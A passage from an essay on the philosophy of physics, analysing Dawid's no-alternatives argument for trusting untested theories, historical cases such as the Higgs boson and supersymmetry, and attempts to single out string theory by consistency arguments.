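From these assumptions it follows that P(T | F) is greater than P(T), so a failed search always raises the probability of the theory. To see why, let yᵢ be the probability that there are i alternatives, tᵢ the probability of T in that case, dⱼ the probability of difficulty level j, and fᵢⱼ the probability of a failed search with i alternatives at that level. Then

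P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = Σ dⱼ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ)

where the sum runs over every difficulty level and every pair of numbers with i smaller than k. By the third and fourth assumptions, neither of the differences in brackets is ever negative. By the fifth, both are positive at least once. The total is therefore positive, which is what it means for F to raise the probability of T.

Frederik Herzberg's *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) shows that a more general version of the theorem does not need the second assumption. This is an improvement, because a harder problem might well have fewer solutions.

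The theorem also holds if there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as this isn't certain. Evidence can even make an infinite expected number of alternatives finite. Suppose the probability of 2 alternatives is 1/2, of 4 is 1/4, of 8 is 1/8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected number, which is therefore infinite, even though there is a 75% chance of at most four alternatives. If the chance that a search finds no alternatives is 1/2 when there are 2, 1/4 when there are 4, and so on, a failed search reduces the expected number from infinity to 3. Dawid and colleagues prove that no evidence can turn a finite expected number into an infinite one.

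### A toy case

The theorem says that belief should rise but not by how much. The following numbers are invented to show what the answer depends on. Suppose a theory has either no rivals, with a probability of 0.2, or nine, with a probability of 0.8. If it has none, it is certain to be right. If it has nine, it has a 1 in 10 chance. Before any search, the probability that it is right is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

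Suppose that if there were nine rivals, a search would miss all of them 20% of the time. If there are none, it is bound to find none. The chance of finding none is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, and the probability that the theory is right, given that the search finds none, is

(0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1) / 0.36 = 0.60

The theory began as probably wrong and is now probably right, though nobody has tested it. But if the search would miss all nine rivals 95% of the time, the result is

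(0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.1) / 0.96 = 0.29

This is almost exactly where it started. Both searches satisfy the theorem, and only the first gives anyone a reason to change their mind.

Failing to find rivals to a theory is also evidence that the search was poor. Suppose physicists think they are equally likely to have made a good search or a poor one. Finding no rivals then raises the probability of the theory from 0.28 to 0.37, but it raises the probability that the search was poor from 0.50 to 0.73. As Dawid and colleagues acknowledge, the failure may support the view that the problem is too hard for current science more than it supports the theory.

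Physicists would need to know how good their search for alternatives was, and that is difficult to judge from inside a field. Rovelli's worry that people pile up arguments for what they already believe applies here too, since those who trust a theory are likely to think that others have looked hard enough for alternatives. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), a critical reply to Dawid, emphasises developing many competing theories and argues that doing so makes unexpected connections more convincing. Dawid agrees at least that competition is desirable, and argues in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation* (2020) that his view gives physicists a reason to pursue alternative programmes rather than suppress them. In the toy case, physicists who want to raise their confidence from 0.29 to 0.60 have to search more thoroughly, and they may find a rival.

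### How much support the argument gives

Any increase in probability counts as confirmation in the Bayesian sense, so the theorem does not establish that the increase is large. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger admitted on their publisher's blog that it "may only be a tiny little bit".

Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, considers this a serious problem for Dawid's programme. Dawid wants to show that physicists can have substantial trust in an untested theory, but the proof shows only that their trust should rise by some unknown amount. Menon also argues that the increase is large only if someone starts with a peculiar set of probabilities for the number of alternatives, which he compares to gerrymandering, drawing electoral boundaries to produce a desired result.

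The toy case partly supports Menon, because it starts with a 20% chance that there are no rivals at all. Suppose instead that there are either 99 rivals or 999, with equal probability, and that the theory is as likely to be right as any of them. Its initial probability is then 0.0055. Even if the search proved that there were only 99 rivals, the probability would rise only to 0.01. The argument can make a theory probable only for someone who already thinks there is a fair chance that it has very few rivals.

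Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that such starting probabilities are reasonable in a successful field. If theories in a field have often passed their tests, they probably had few alternatives, and the next theory may also have few. Dawid and his co-authors had already suggested using a field's record this way, an approach statisticians call empirical Bayes.

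This is a good reply, but it shifts the support for the theory from the search for alternatives to the field's record. Suppose the record raises the initial probability that the theory has no rivals from 0.2 to 0.5. The theory then has a 0.55 chance of being right before anyone looks for alternatives. A good search that finds none raises this to 0.85, and a poor one only to 0.56. With a poor search, nearly all the confidence comes from the record, so it is justified only if the record is relevant to the theory.

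String theory shows how hard it can be to say whether the evidence for a theory has grown stronger. A review of Dawid's 2013 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks how he would explain why string theorists had become more cautious over the previous decade, although nothing had happened to make the field's methods look less reliable. In *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, Dawid says that string theorists were overconfident in the 1990s about completing the theory, but that the arguments for it look no weaker now than 25 years ago.

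Another 25 years without a convincing alternative may not have made the arguments stronger. Dawid also says that decades of work have not come close to a complete formulation of any theory of quantum gravity. That suggests that the problem is extremely hard, which is the other explanation for a failed search. Without a complete formulation, nobody can yet be sure that string theory itself solves the problem either.

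### Viability and truth

Dawid argues for what he calls a theory's viability, so even a large increase in probability would apply to the theory's viability and not to its truth. A theory is viable in a range of conditions if its predictions agree with all the data that anyone could collect there. In particle physics, the range might include every experiment up to a certain energy. In an interview by Jarlsdotter, *To trust or not to trust theories in contemporary cosmology*, Dawid describes scientists as assessing a theory's chances "at the next stages of empirical testing".

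Dawid has several reasons for assessing a theory's viability rather than its truth. Some of the most successful theories in physics are not strictly true. Physicists know that the standard model, their theory of the known particles and the forces between them apart from gravity, is only an approximation to a more fundamental theory. Many also suspect that the standard calculations of quantum field theory, if carried far enough, would stop converging on a definite value. If such a theory is inconsistent, the probability that it is strictly true is zero, and no evidence can raise it. Viability also has a clearer connection with observation, which makes it easier to say what a high probability means. Finally, assessing viability keeps the method from being applied to theories that predict nothing, since these are trivially viable and no evidence is needed to show it.

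Dawid and colleagues' model makes the no-alternatives argument easier to defend by counting theories as the same if they make the same predictions. Two such accounts of quantum mechanics count as one theory even if particles have definite positions in only one of them. If the aim were truth, they would be rivals, and physicists could hardly say that they had found no alternatives. Dawid and colleagues add that anyone could then produce infinitely many more by inserting variables that make no difference to what is observed.

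A theory can be viable without being true. Newton's theory of gravity is viable for slow objects in weak gravity, to the precision that engineers usually need, but in general relativity there is no gravitational force. A realist therefore also has to argue that a theory which passes its tests is probably approximately true, at least in the parts that produce its success. This is the no-miracles argument again, with all its difficulties, applied to a success that has not happened yet.

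The extra step also lowers the probability. Suppose the theory in the toy case has reached a 0.60 probability of passing its tests, and that 80% of theories that pass such tests are approximately true in their claims about unobservable things. Suppose also that the theory is not approximately true if it fails. The probability that it is approximately true is then 0.60 × 0.80, or 0.48. Someone could reasonably expect this theory to pass its tests without believing its claims about unobservable things.

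The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says that a constructive empiricist could accept everything Dawid claims without concluding that the theory in question is true, and that his position may look like a surrender to constructive empiricism. It sees a difference if a theory implies that it is final, as Dawid thinks string theory does, because no deeper theory would then replace it. Finality would help against the pessimistic meta-induction, but a final theory could still have rivals that make all the same predictions.

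### Whether the proof assumes what empiricists deny

Empiricists, in this debate, think that only evidence about a theory's own subject matter can support it. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, argues that the theorem cannot persuade them, because its fourth and fifth assumptions make the probability of a theory depend on how many alternatives it has. The number of alternatives to a theory of gravity is not a fact about gravity, so an empiricist will ask why it should affect the theory's probability.

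Dawid and his co-authors argue that scientists have no perfectly reliable way to pick the right theory, so they are more likely to have picked it if there are fewer theories to choose from. Van Basshuysen objects that scientists do not choose theories at random. If scientists' choice of a theory is a reason to believe it, that choice is already evidence from outside the theory's subject matter. The other obvious justification is to give every possible theory the same probability, but he doubts that anyone can sensibly do this for theories they know nothing about.

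The assumptions do not require the theories to be equally probable. If ten theories make incompatible predictions about the same experiments, at most one of them can be right about everything observable, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1 and average at most 0.1. It is consistent to give one theory a probability of 0.5 however many rivals it has, but if nobody has tested the theory, it is hard to see what could justify this. An empiricist can also refuse to assign any probability to an untested theory, and then the theorem does not apply. But Dawid can ask how this person decides what a successful test shows, since that also depends on what unknown rivals would predict.

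Van Basshuysen also offers a numerical counterexample. Ten theories each have a probability of 0.10, and a background hypothesis follows from five of them, so its probability is 0.50. When scientists rule out one of these five, the probability of each of the nine remaining theories rises to about 0.11, and that of the background hypothesis falls to about 0.44. Because the background hypothesis has become less probable, he then lowers the probabilities of the four remaining theories that imply it to slightly below 0.10. This seems to count the same evidence twice, since the background hypothesis became less probable only because scientists ruled out one theory, and the first step had already taken that into account.

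The assumptions can also fail in a more serious way. Scientists look only for alternatives that meet certain requirements, and the correct theory may not meet them. A detective who assumes that a thief had a key, and learns that only the caretaker had one, has no other suspects. But if the thief came in through a window, having the only key is not evidence of the caretaker's guilt.

In the toy case, suppose there is a 50% chance that the correct theory breaks one of the requirements, however many rivals there are. All the probabilities are then halved, so a good search that finds no rivals raises the theory's probability from 0.14 to only 0.30, and the theory is still probably wrong. If strict requirements explain both why there are so few rivals and why scientists have missed the correct theory, having fewer rivals could be a bad sign. The fourth assumption would then be false, and a failed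 search could lower the theory's probability.

### Whether past success adds anything

Another critic argues that Dawid's appeal to past success gives no additional reason to trust a new theory. New theories in physics usually build on older ones and have to reproduce their successful predictions, which physicists already take into account when they develop and test the new theory. Since Dawid's three arguments depend on one another, the failure of one casts doubt on all of them.

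The objection is right that nobody should count the same success twice in the same way. String theory earns no extra credit for results it has to reproduce anyway. But Dawid uses the record to judge how many new theories could reproduce the older theory's predictions, including theories nobody has thought of. Those predictions support every such theory, so they cannot show how many there are. How often physicists' untested theories have turned out right is at least some evidence about that.

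The past success of earlier theories is a reason to trust a new one only if the new theory resembles them in the ways that mattered to their success. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks whether what is now called string theory still belongs to the tradition of particle physics that produced the earlier successes, since some of its methods are quite different. If a new theory closely resembles only the theory it builds on, the record contains just one relevant case.

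The record also has to include the failures. If historians remember ten theories that physicists trusted before testing them, eight of which succeeded, the success rate looks like 80%. If they have forgotten another thirty that failed, the actual rate is 20%.

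## How hypotheses trusted before their tests have fared

Dawid's argument from past success depends on how often physicists have been right about hypotheses they trusted before testing them. Rovelli agrees that theorists have always trusted some ideas early, but says tests often prove them wrong. There are well-known cases to support each side.

### Atoms

John Dalton published his atomic theory in 1808. By the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell and others had developed the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as many moving molecules and explains how its pressure depends on its temperature. But nobody could see a molecule or reliably weigh one. In 1896 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald still insisted that scientists had to measure the things a theory introduced before regarding the theory as confirmed.

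In 1908 Jean Perrin found a way to weigh molecules indirectly. Air gets thinner with height because gravity pulls its molecules down while their random motion spreads them out. The density of a pure oxygen atmosphere at room temperature would halve about every 5.4 kilometres. If grains in Brownian motion behave like very heavy molecules, they should thin out in the same way over a much shorter distance. Perrin suspended equal-sized grains of gamboge, a yellow resin, in water and counted them at different heights under a microscope. Their number halved about every 0.03 millimetres.

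The first distance is about 180 million times the second, so each grain weighed as much in water as 180 million oxygen molecules. Perrin calculated a grain's weight from its size and density, and from that the weight of one molecule. His result implies about 7 × 10^23 molecules in 32 grams of oxygen, and the modern figure is 6.02 × 10^23. The other methods he compared gave values from about 6 × 10^23 to 7.5 × 10^23. That year, Ostwald announced that he now accepted the existence of atoms.

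This was a success for those who had trusted the atomic theory, but the theory had already been tested before Perrin. In 1860, for example, Maxwell derived the surprising result that a gas's viscosity does not depend on its density, and experiments confirmed it. The believers were also only partly right. Dalton thought atoms were indivisible, but by 1908 physicists knew that they contain electrons.

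### The Higgs boson

In 1964 Peter Higgs and, independently, Robert Brout and François Englert described how a field that fills all of space could give mass to the particles that carry forces. Physicists needed something like this because their equations seemed to require carriers with no mass, whereas the weak nuclear force has such a short range that its carriers must be heavy. The theory also predicted a particle associated with the field, the Higgs boson, but did not fix its mass, so experimenters did not know how powerful a collider they would need.

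In 1983 physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found the carriers of the weak force, with about the masses that electroweak theory predicted. By 2000 experiments at another CERN collider had ruled out a Higgs boson lighter than about 114 GeV (a proton's mass is about 1 GeV). Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider found the particle at 125 GeV in 2012, 48 years after it was proposed.

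Dawid considers this a clear case in which physicists were right to be confident before the test, because they knew of no convincing alternative and the rest of the standard model had done so well. They also knew that without a Higgs boson or some other new effect, the standard model gives probabilities above 100% for certain collisions at energies of around 1,000 GeV. The collider could reach such energies, so it was almost bound to find one or the other.

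That something did not have to be a Higgs boson. In a rival theory called technicolor, bound pairs of new particles take the place of the Higgs field. Precise measurements had counted against the simplest versions of technicolor by the 1990s, but some physicists still doubted that the Higgs boson existed, including Stephen Hawking, who lost a 100-dollar bet against it.

### Vacuum birefringence

Quantum electrodynamics implies that a strong magnetic field makes empty space birefringent, as a calcite crystal is. Light passes through a birefringent medium at different speeds depending on its polarisation, the direction in which the light's electric field vibrates. The *Ad Astra White Paper* (2026) traces the underlying idea to Werner Heisenberg and Hans Euler in 1936 and the prediction of birefringence to a 1952 work by John Toll.

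The effect is extremely small in any magnetic field a laboratory can produce. But magnetars, a rare kind of neutron star, have fields above 10^14 gauss, about ten billion times as strong as a good permanent magnet. X-rays from different parts of a magnetar's surface start out with different polarisations, which would partly cancel out at a telescope. If the vacuum is birefringent, each ray's polarisation keeps turning to follow the magnetic field until the ray is far from the star, where the field is much more orderly. The X-rays should then arrive more strongly polarised.

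In March and April 2025, the IXPE satellite observed a magnetar for more than 140 hours. Stewart, Dinh Thi and colleagues (2025), in *Vacuum birefringence and the polarized X-ray emission from a radio magnetar*, found that its X-rays were about 46% polarised on average, and around 80% at low energies during part of each rotation. They inferred from the star's radio pulses that its magnetic axis lies within a few degrees of its spin axis and that we see it almost from above the pole. They argue that such high polarisation is hard to explain from that angle without vacuum birefringence. *Nature* published the result in August 2026, and NASA said it "could be the first time" that anyone had observed the effect directly.

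Taverna, Turolla and colleagues (2026), in *The long quest for vacuum birefringence in magnetars*, analysed the same X-ray data and reached a different conclusion. From the way the polarisation changes as the star turns, they infer that the magnetic axis is tilted by about 20 degrees and that we see the star nearly from the side. They also think the X-rays come from a hot spot only about 1.2 kilometres in radius. The magnetic field hardly changes direction across such a small spot, so the polarisations would not cancel out much even without vacuum birefringence. In their simulation, the X-rays were almost equally polarised with and without it.

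They concede that the data do not rule out the other geometry. George Younes, one of Stewart's co-authors, said in Physics World's *Has vacuum birefringence been seen at long last?* that Taverna's group was ignoring about 60 years of research on radio pulsars. Taverna and colleagues suggest looking at stars that emit X-rays from a wider area, such as magnetars during an outburst.

So the case is still open after 90 years. *Imaging X-ray Polarimetry Explorer* (2026), a review of the satellite's results, notes that most models of magnetars already include vacuum birefringence, although the data do not yet strictly require it. Including it is reasonable because quantum electrodynamics has passed so many tests, but physicists must then also compare the data with models that leave the effect out, as both groups did. Even a clear detection would mainly support trusting the consequences of well-tested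 theories, and would be weak evidence for trusting a new theory.

### Supersymmetry at the Large Hadron Collider

Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find the particles predicted by supersymmetry as well as the Higgs boson. According to supersymmetry, every known kind of particle has a partner with a different spin. Theorists developed the idea in the 1970s and later found that it could solve several other problems. The lightest partner might be the dark matter that astronomers infer from the motions of galaxies, and adding the partners makes the strengths of three of the forces converge at very high energies. Dawid counts unexpected connections like these in a theory's favour.

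The main reason to expect the partners at this collider was naturalness, the principle that a theory should not depend on huge quantities cancelling almost perfectly. The square of the Higgs boson's mass is about 15,600 GeV². If unknown heavy particles contributed 10,000,000,000 GeV² to it, everything else would have to contribute −9,999,984,400 GeV². In a supersymmetric theory, particles and their partners contribute with opposite signs, so most of these contributions cancel automatically. But they cancel well only if the partners are not too heavy, which should have put the partners within the collider's reach.

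The Large Hadron Collider began its main research programme in 2010 and has found no supersymmetric partners. In the simplest scenarios, its searches have ruled out gluinos, the partners of the particles that carry the strong force, with masses up to about 2,300 GeV, and partners of the top quark up to about 1,200 GeV. The limits are much weaker for partners that are unaffected by the strong force, or that are nearly as light as the particles they decay into. Supersymmetry could still be correct if the partners are heavier, but much of the original reason for expecting them no longer applies.

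Nowry (2024), in *The Shortcomings of Extra-Empirical Justifications for String Theory*, argues that this makes Dawid's argument from past success less trustworthy. A defender of Dawid could reply that supersymmetry never passed the no-alternatives test, because physicists knew of other ways to keep the Higgs boson light, including technicolor. But technicolor was also a known alternative to the Higgs boson, so if it rules out counting supersymmetry as a failure, it seems also to rule out counting the Higgs boson as a success.

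### The record of naturalness

Profumo (2026), in *What Naturalness Measures*, argues that physicists use the word "naturalness" for three different ideas. The first is that a quantity can naturally be small if setting it to zero would make the theory more symmetrical, as with the mass of the electron. The second is that physics at low energies should not depend on the details of physics at much higher energies, an expectation that the Higgs boson's mass seems to violate. The third is a numerical measure of fine-tuning, which is how much a prediction changes when one of the theory's parameters changes slightly.

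Profumo's main criticism is that this number depends on which parameters a physicist treats as fundamental. Suppose a theory predicts a quantity y = e^p, and p is 20. Raising p by 1% raises y by about 22%, so the theory looks fine-tuned. But another physicist could write the same theory with q = e^p as its parameter, and then raising q by 1% raises y by only 1%.

Naturalness has had some success. In 1974 Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used the tiny difference in mass between two kinds of particle called kaons to estimate that the then-undiscovered charm quark had a mass of about 1.5 GeV. Experimenters discovered particles containing it later that year. A similar argument from the masses of pions implies that something new should appear below about 0.85 GeV, and the rho meson appears at 0.77 GeV. This example is much less impressive, because physicists made the argument in hindsight, after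 experimenters had found the rho meson in 1961.

Profumo argues that these successes depended on definite facts about symmetry and sensitivity, and so do not support the claim that a theory with a high fine-tuning number is implausible. This answers anyone who would use them, in an argument like Dawid's, as a reason to trust naturalness elsewhere. The distinction is useful, but it does not account for the collider result, because Profumo accepts that the expectation about high and low energies was well grounded for the Higgs boson, and so far it has failed there too.

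Profumo also thinks that physicists would not have spoken of a crisis if they had trusted naturalness only as much as the evidence allowed. That may be true of some of them, but they had other reasons for dismay. They had used naturalness to estimate which energies to search, and without it they have much less idea how large the next collider needs to be.

*It's all in your head* (2026) defends fine-tuning arguments on Bayesian grounds. It argues that their probabilities can represent our own uncertainty, so the arguments do not require the constants of nature to have been set by chance. Suppose one theory allows a constant to have any value up to 1,000 and another requires it to be below 10. If we spread our uncertainty evenly over the values the first theory allows, a value below 10 has a 1% chance under that theory, so finding one favours the second theory by 100 to 1. But if we spread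 it evenly over powers of ten, from 0.001 to 1,000, the chance is 67% and the same finding favours the second theory by only 1.5 to 1. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder has objected that nobody has a good way to choose between such distributions, and the Bayesian defence does not remove that difficulty.

### Poincaré's ether

Nowry also applies Dawid's arguments to an ether theory of light from about 1900, which Hendrik Lorentz developed and Henri Poincaré improved. According to Nowry, these arguments would have supported Poincaré's version as strongly as they support string theory today.

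The theory made unexpected connections. In 1851 Hippolyte Fizeau had sent light through moving water and found that the light gained only part of the water's speed. The result roughly agreed with Fresnel's formula, by which the light gains a fraction 1 − 1/N² of the water's speed. N is the speed of light in empty space divided by its speed in still water, about 1.33, so the fraction is 0.43. Fresnel had devised the formula specifically to explain observations of starlight, but Lorentz could derive it from a much more general theory. The field also had a good record, since Maxwell had already shown that light is an electromagnetic wave.

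To explain why Michelson and Morley could not detect the Earth's motion through the ether, Lorentz proposed that moving objects shrink along their direction of motion. At the Earth's orbital speed, they would shrink by about one part in 200 million. By 1905 Poincaré had corrected Lorentz's equations so that no experiment could detect motion through the ether. That same year, Einstein published special relativity, which does not require an ether.

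It is less clear that the theory passed the no-alternatives test. For example, George Stokes and Heinrich Hertz had proposed that the Earth drags the ether along with it, although experiments had ruled this out. These theories all assumed that there is an ether, and a search limited to such theories could not have found Einstein's.

Nowry describes Poincaré's theory as refuted, but its equations give the same results as special relativity for these experiments. If v is the speed of the water and c is the speed of light in empty space, Einstein's rule for adding speeds gives the light in Fizeau's experiment a speed of

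(c/N + v) / (1 + v/(cN)) ≈ c/N + v(1 − 1/N²)

which is Fresnel's formula again. Physicists gave up the ether because it had become unnecessary, and not because an experiment had favoured Einstein's equations over Poincaré's. Dawid claims only that his arguments support a theory's viability, so by his own standard they would have given a good result here. They would have misled anyone who took them as evidence that the ether exists, which is a more serious problem for realists than for Dawid.

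### Counting successes and failures

Atoms, the Higgs boson, supersymmetric particles and the ether are too few cases to show how often hypotheses trusted before their tests succeed. Even if someone had chosen these four at random, two successes (atoms and the Higgs boson) out of four would be statistically compatible with a long-run success rate of anything from about 7% to 93%.

They are not a random sample, either, because a famous discovery is easier to remember than a search that found nothing. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed a theory that unified three of the forces. It implied that protons decay, and physicists estimated their average lifetime at roughly 10^31 years. A tank holding a few thousand tonnes of water contains about 10^33 protons, so around a hundred should have decayed each year. In the 1980s, experimenters watched such tanks and saw no decays, which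 ruled out the simplest version of the theory. Rovelli adds that string theorists predicted black holes at CERN and deviations from Newton's law of gravity at distances below a millimetre, and that neither prediction came true.

True hypotheses also tend to be confirmed sooner than false ones are refuted. Finding supersymmetric particles would show that they exist, but an unsuccessful search leaves open the possibility that they are heavier than the search could detect. Suppose physicists trust 20 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, and after 50 years they have confirmed 8 of the true ones but refuted only 3 of the false ones. The success rate among the settled cases is then 8 out of 11, or 73%, although only half of the 20 hypotheses are true.

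Success can also be hard to judge. Pablo Ruiz de Olano, who thinks Dawid's analysis gives non-empirical confirmation too central a role, discusses J. J. Sakurai's theory of the strong nuclear force. In 1960 Sakurai argued from a general symmetry principle that certain new particles must carry this force. Experimenters found such particles within a year or so, including the rho meson. Sakurai's prediction succeeded, but his theory was wrong about what these particles are. Physicists later concluded that they consist of quarks and antiquarks, and that other particles, called gluons, carry the force.

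"Trusted" is just as vague. Some physicists who worked on supersymmetry thought it was probably true, and others only thought it was worth testing. Few wrote down a probability beforehand, and the rest may misremember how confident they were.

Even so, these cases seem to follow a pattern. The Higgs boson completed a theory that had already passed many tests, and vacuum birefringence follows from another. Supersymmetry, by contrast, adds a new principle. *Perspectives and Questions* (2025) points out that it also needs extra assumptions to fit the real world, such as a rule called R-parity that keeps protons reasonably stable. Each extra assumption makes the hypothesis more likely to be wrong.

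But extending a tested theory does not guarantee success. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's law of gravity to calculate that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, and astronomers found Neptune within about a degree of where he said it would be. In 1859 he tried to explain the odd motion of Mercury in the same way, by proposing unseen matter closer to the sun. Astronomers searched for decades for a planet there, which they called Vulcan, but it does not exist. When the Higgs boson was proposed in 1964, it involved a new kind of field, and physicists had never found an elementary particle without spin. It is easier to see it as a mere extension of tested theory now that we know it exists.

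A fair sample would have to start from lists physicists made before they knew the results, such as the hypotheses that the planners of a new collider hoped to test. Researchers would record how probable physicists thought each hypothesis was, what result would count as success, and when to stop waiting. They would also decide in advance which hypotheses extend tested theories and which add new principles, and would keep reporting the unsettled cases. They could then check whether about 80% of the hypotheses that physicists had given an 80% chance passed their tests. Because a test can take as long as the 48 years for the Higgs boson, collecting enough cases could take most of a century.

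## Whether string theory's rivals can be ruled out by argument

Physicists who have to judge string theory today cannot wait most of a century for a better record. Some are trying to argue more directly, by proving that only string theory satisfies certain general principles, such as the rule that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1. If they succeeded, it would no longer matter how thoroughly anyone had searched for alternatives.

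### What string theory claims

The basic objects in string theory are thin threads, some open, with two loose ends, and some closed into loops. From a distance, each way a string can vibrate looks like a different kind of particle. One vibration of a closed string has the properties of a graviton, the hypothetical particle that carries gravity, and vibrations of open strings could account for the other known particles. The theory requires ten dimensions of space and time, so string theorists suppose that six dimensions of space are curled up too tightly for anyone to notice.

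String theory's link with gravity was a surprise, which Dawid counts in its favour. Physicists first developed the theory around 1970 to describe the strong nuclear force, and in 1974 John Schwarz and Joël Scherk realised that it included gravity. Caltech's *string theory emerges from almost nothing* quotes Schwarz as recalling that they had "no prior interest in gravity".

The science journalist Wolchover, in *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?*, puts the size of strings at about 10^-33 centimetres. Physicists need higher energies to see smaller things, and they would need roughly 10^19 GeV to see strings of that size. The Large Hadron Collider reaches about 14,000 GeV. A collider with the same magnets would need a ring around 2,000 light years long to reach 10^19 GeV. Some versions of string theory have larger strings, but the theory does not require them.

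String theory makes a definite prediction. Cheung, Remmen and colleagues (2025) write in *Strings from Almost Nothing* that collisions between gravitons should produce a particular series of heavy particles with higher and higher spin. They accept that no experiment will test this in the foreseeable future, and perhaps ever.

String theory's predictions at lower energies are also hard to test, because its six extra dimensions can curl up in at least 10^500 ways, each giving a universe with different particles and forces. Suppose physicists measured 20 constants of nature, each precisely enough to rule out all but one in ten billion of its possible values. If the universes were spread evenly over the possible values, about one in 10^200 would match all 20 measurements, which would still leave 10^300 universes. At least one would almost certainly match whatever values physicists found, so a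 match would hardly support the theory.

### Counting the states of a black hole

String theorists' best-known success is a calculation about black holes. In the early 1970s Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking concluded that a black hole has an entropy of

S = A/4

where A is the area of its surface, measured in units of about 2.6 × 10^-66 square centimetres. In other areas of physics, an entropy of S means that a thing's microscopic parts can be arranged in about e^S ways without changing how it looks from outside. But general relativity describes a black hole by little more than its mass, charge and rotation, so nobody knew what there was to arrange.

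In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa modelled a black hole as a stack of D-branes, which are surfaces on which open strings can end. In a common version of the calculation, the black hole contains N₁ branes of one kind, N₅ of another, and n units of momentum around a small circle. General relativity gives its area, and a quarter of that area is

S = 2π√(N₁N₅n)

To count the arrangements, physicists imagine gravity becoming so weak that the branes no longer form a black hole. They then work out how many ways the strings attached to the branes can share the momentum. For large n the answer is e^S, with the same S. If N₁ and N₅ are both 10 and n is 10,000, S is about 6,283 and there are about 10^2,729 arrangements. Supersymmetry ensures that the number stays the same when gravity returns to full strength.

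The string calculation gave the correct factor of one quarter without any adjustable constant. In loop quantum gravity, the standard calculation also makes entropy proportional to area, but physicists get the quarter by choosing the value of a free constant. The string calculation could have failed, so its success deserves some weight. However, it is exact only for a special supersymmetric black hole in five dimensions, with the largest possible charge for its mass. Nobody has measured a black hole's entropy, so the agreement is between two calculations. If Bekenstein and Hawking were right, every correct theory of quantum gravity must give the same answer, including any that nobody has thought of.

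Results like this made many string theorists very confident in the 1990s. According to Dawid, critics from rival research programmes replied in the early 2000s that without tests, every theory of quantum gravity was equally speculative. He says string theorists now usually defend their work as worth pursuing and avoid saying how likely the theory is to be right. Dawid himself thinks the arguments for its viability are as good as ever, which is a bolder claim than many of them make in public.

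### An earlier hope and Veneziano's formula

The idea of deriving a theory from consistency alone is older than string theory. In the 1950s physicists could not use quantum field theory to calculate the effects of the strong force, because the force was too strong for their approximations. Many turned to scattering amplitudes, numbers that give the probability of each outcome when particles collide. Van Leeuwen (2024) recounts in *From S-matrix theory to strings* that Geoffrey Chew conjectured that a few principles would allow only one set of amplitudes, and so fix every property of the strongly interacting particles. Physicists called this the bootstrap. Nobody could carry it out, and in practice physicists had to put measured values into their equations.

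In 1968 Gabriele Veneziano found a formula with many of the properties they wanted. In its simplest form, and in suitable units, it is

A(s, t) = Γ(−s) Γ(−t) / Γ(−s − t)

Here s is the square of the total energy in the collision, and t is minus the square of the momentum the particles exchange. The gamma function Γ extends the factorial beyond whole numbers, with Γ(n + 1) = n! when n is whole.

The formula becomes infinite when s is 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each infinity corresponds to a particle that forms briefly during the collision and whose squared mass is that value of s. The strength of the infinity at s = n, which mathematicians call the residue, is

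(t + 1)(t + 2) … (t + n) / n!

The highest power of t in the residue is the largest spin among the particles with that mass. The squared masses and the largest spin therefore both go up in equal steps. Other physicists soon recognised this as the pattern of a vibrating string, and the formula now describes two open strings scattering off each other.

Veneziano's formula inspired a series of models in which theorists could fix all but one of the parameters by reasoning. Van Leeuwen argues that string theorists turned away from experiment at this stage, before anyone applied the theory to gravity, because they wanted a theory with no adjustable parameters. The theory they developed largely meets that goal, but it has 10^500 solutions to choose from.

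The strong force turned out to be something else. Quantum chromodynamics, a quantum field theory of quarks and gluons, agreed with experiments and replaced the string models. It obeys principles like Chew's, but so would a similar theory with four or five kinds of strong charge instead of three. Those principles could never have singled it out. Komargodski, in *Strings from Massive Higher Spins*, makes the same point with an even simpler example. A field theory with one kind of exchanged particle gives the amplitude

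A(s, t) = λ [1/(s − M²) + 1/(t − M²)]

which meets the basic requirements and has nothing to do with strings. Anyone who wants a unique answer has to assume more.

### From soft collisions to strings

Cheung and his colleagues add two assumptions and work at tree level, an approximation that leaves out processes in which particles briefly appear and vanish in closed loops.

One assumption is ultrasoftness. At high energies, with t fixed, an amplitude behaves like (−s)^α(t), and it is ultrasoft if α(t) falls without limit as t becomes more negative. For Veneziano's formula α(t) is t, so when t is −10, doubling s divides the amplitude by 1,024. String amplitudes are ultrasoft because colliding strings stretch and spin faster instead of concentrating their energy at a point. Ordinary quantum field theory limits how soft collisions can be.

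The other assumption, minimal zeros, concerns the residues. The derivation explains why they have zeros at all:

1. If α(t) is a fraction, (−s)^α(t) jumps in value across the line of positive s, and the infinities along that line produce the jump. If α(t) is a negative whole number, there is no jump, so the residues of the very heavy particles have to be zero. This holds for any tree-level amplitude of the general kind they consider.
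2. If the amplitude is ultrasoft, α(t) passes through every negative whole number, so there are infinitely many of these zeros.
3. Minimal zeros means that the residues, even for light particles, have these zeros and no others. Each residue then keeps all the zeros of the one before it, and dividing it by that one leaves a polynomial in t.
4. Apart from constants, α(t) is the logarithm of this polynomial. If the polynomial kept growing with t at high levels, α(t) would rise as t became more negative, which contradicts ultrasoftness. It must instead approach a constant, with small corrections. For Veneziano's formula it is 1 + t/n, and the logarithm of that is close to t/n when n is large.
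5. It follows that α(t) is itself a polynomial. Comparing how fast the residues grow with how fast the amplitude does shows that α(t) must be a straight line, which makes the squared masses rise in equal steps with the spin.
6. Earlier work had found a family of amplitudes with this pattern and three adjustable parameters. Only one member is ultrasoft, and it is Veneziano's formula.

A similar argument leads to the Virasoro–Shapiro amplitude, the corresponding formula for closed strings and so for gravitons.

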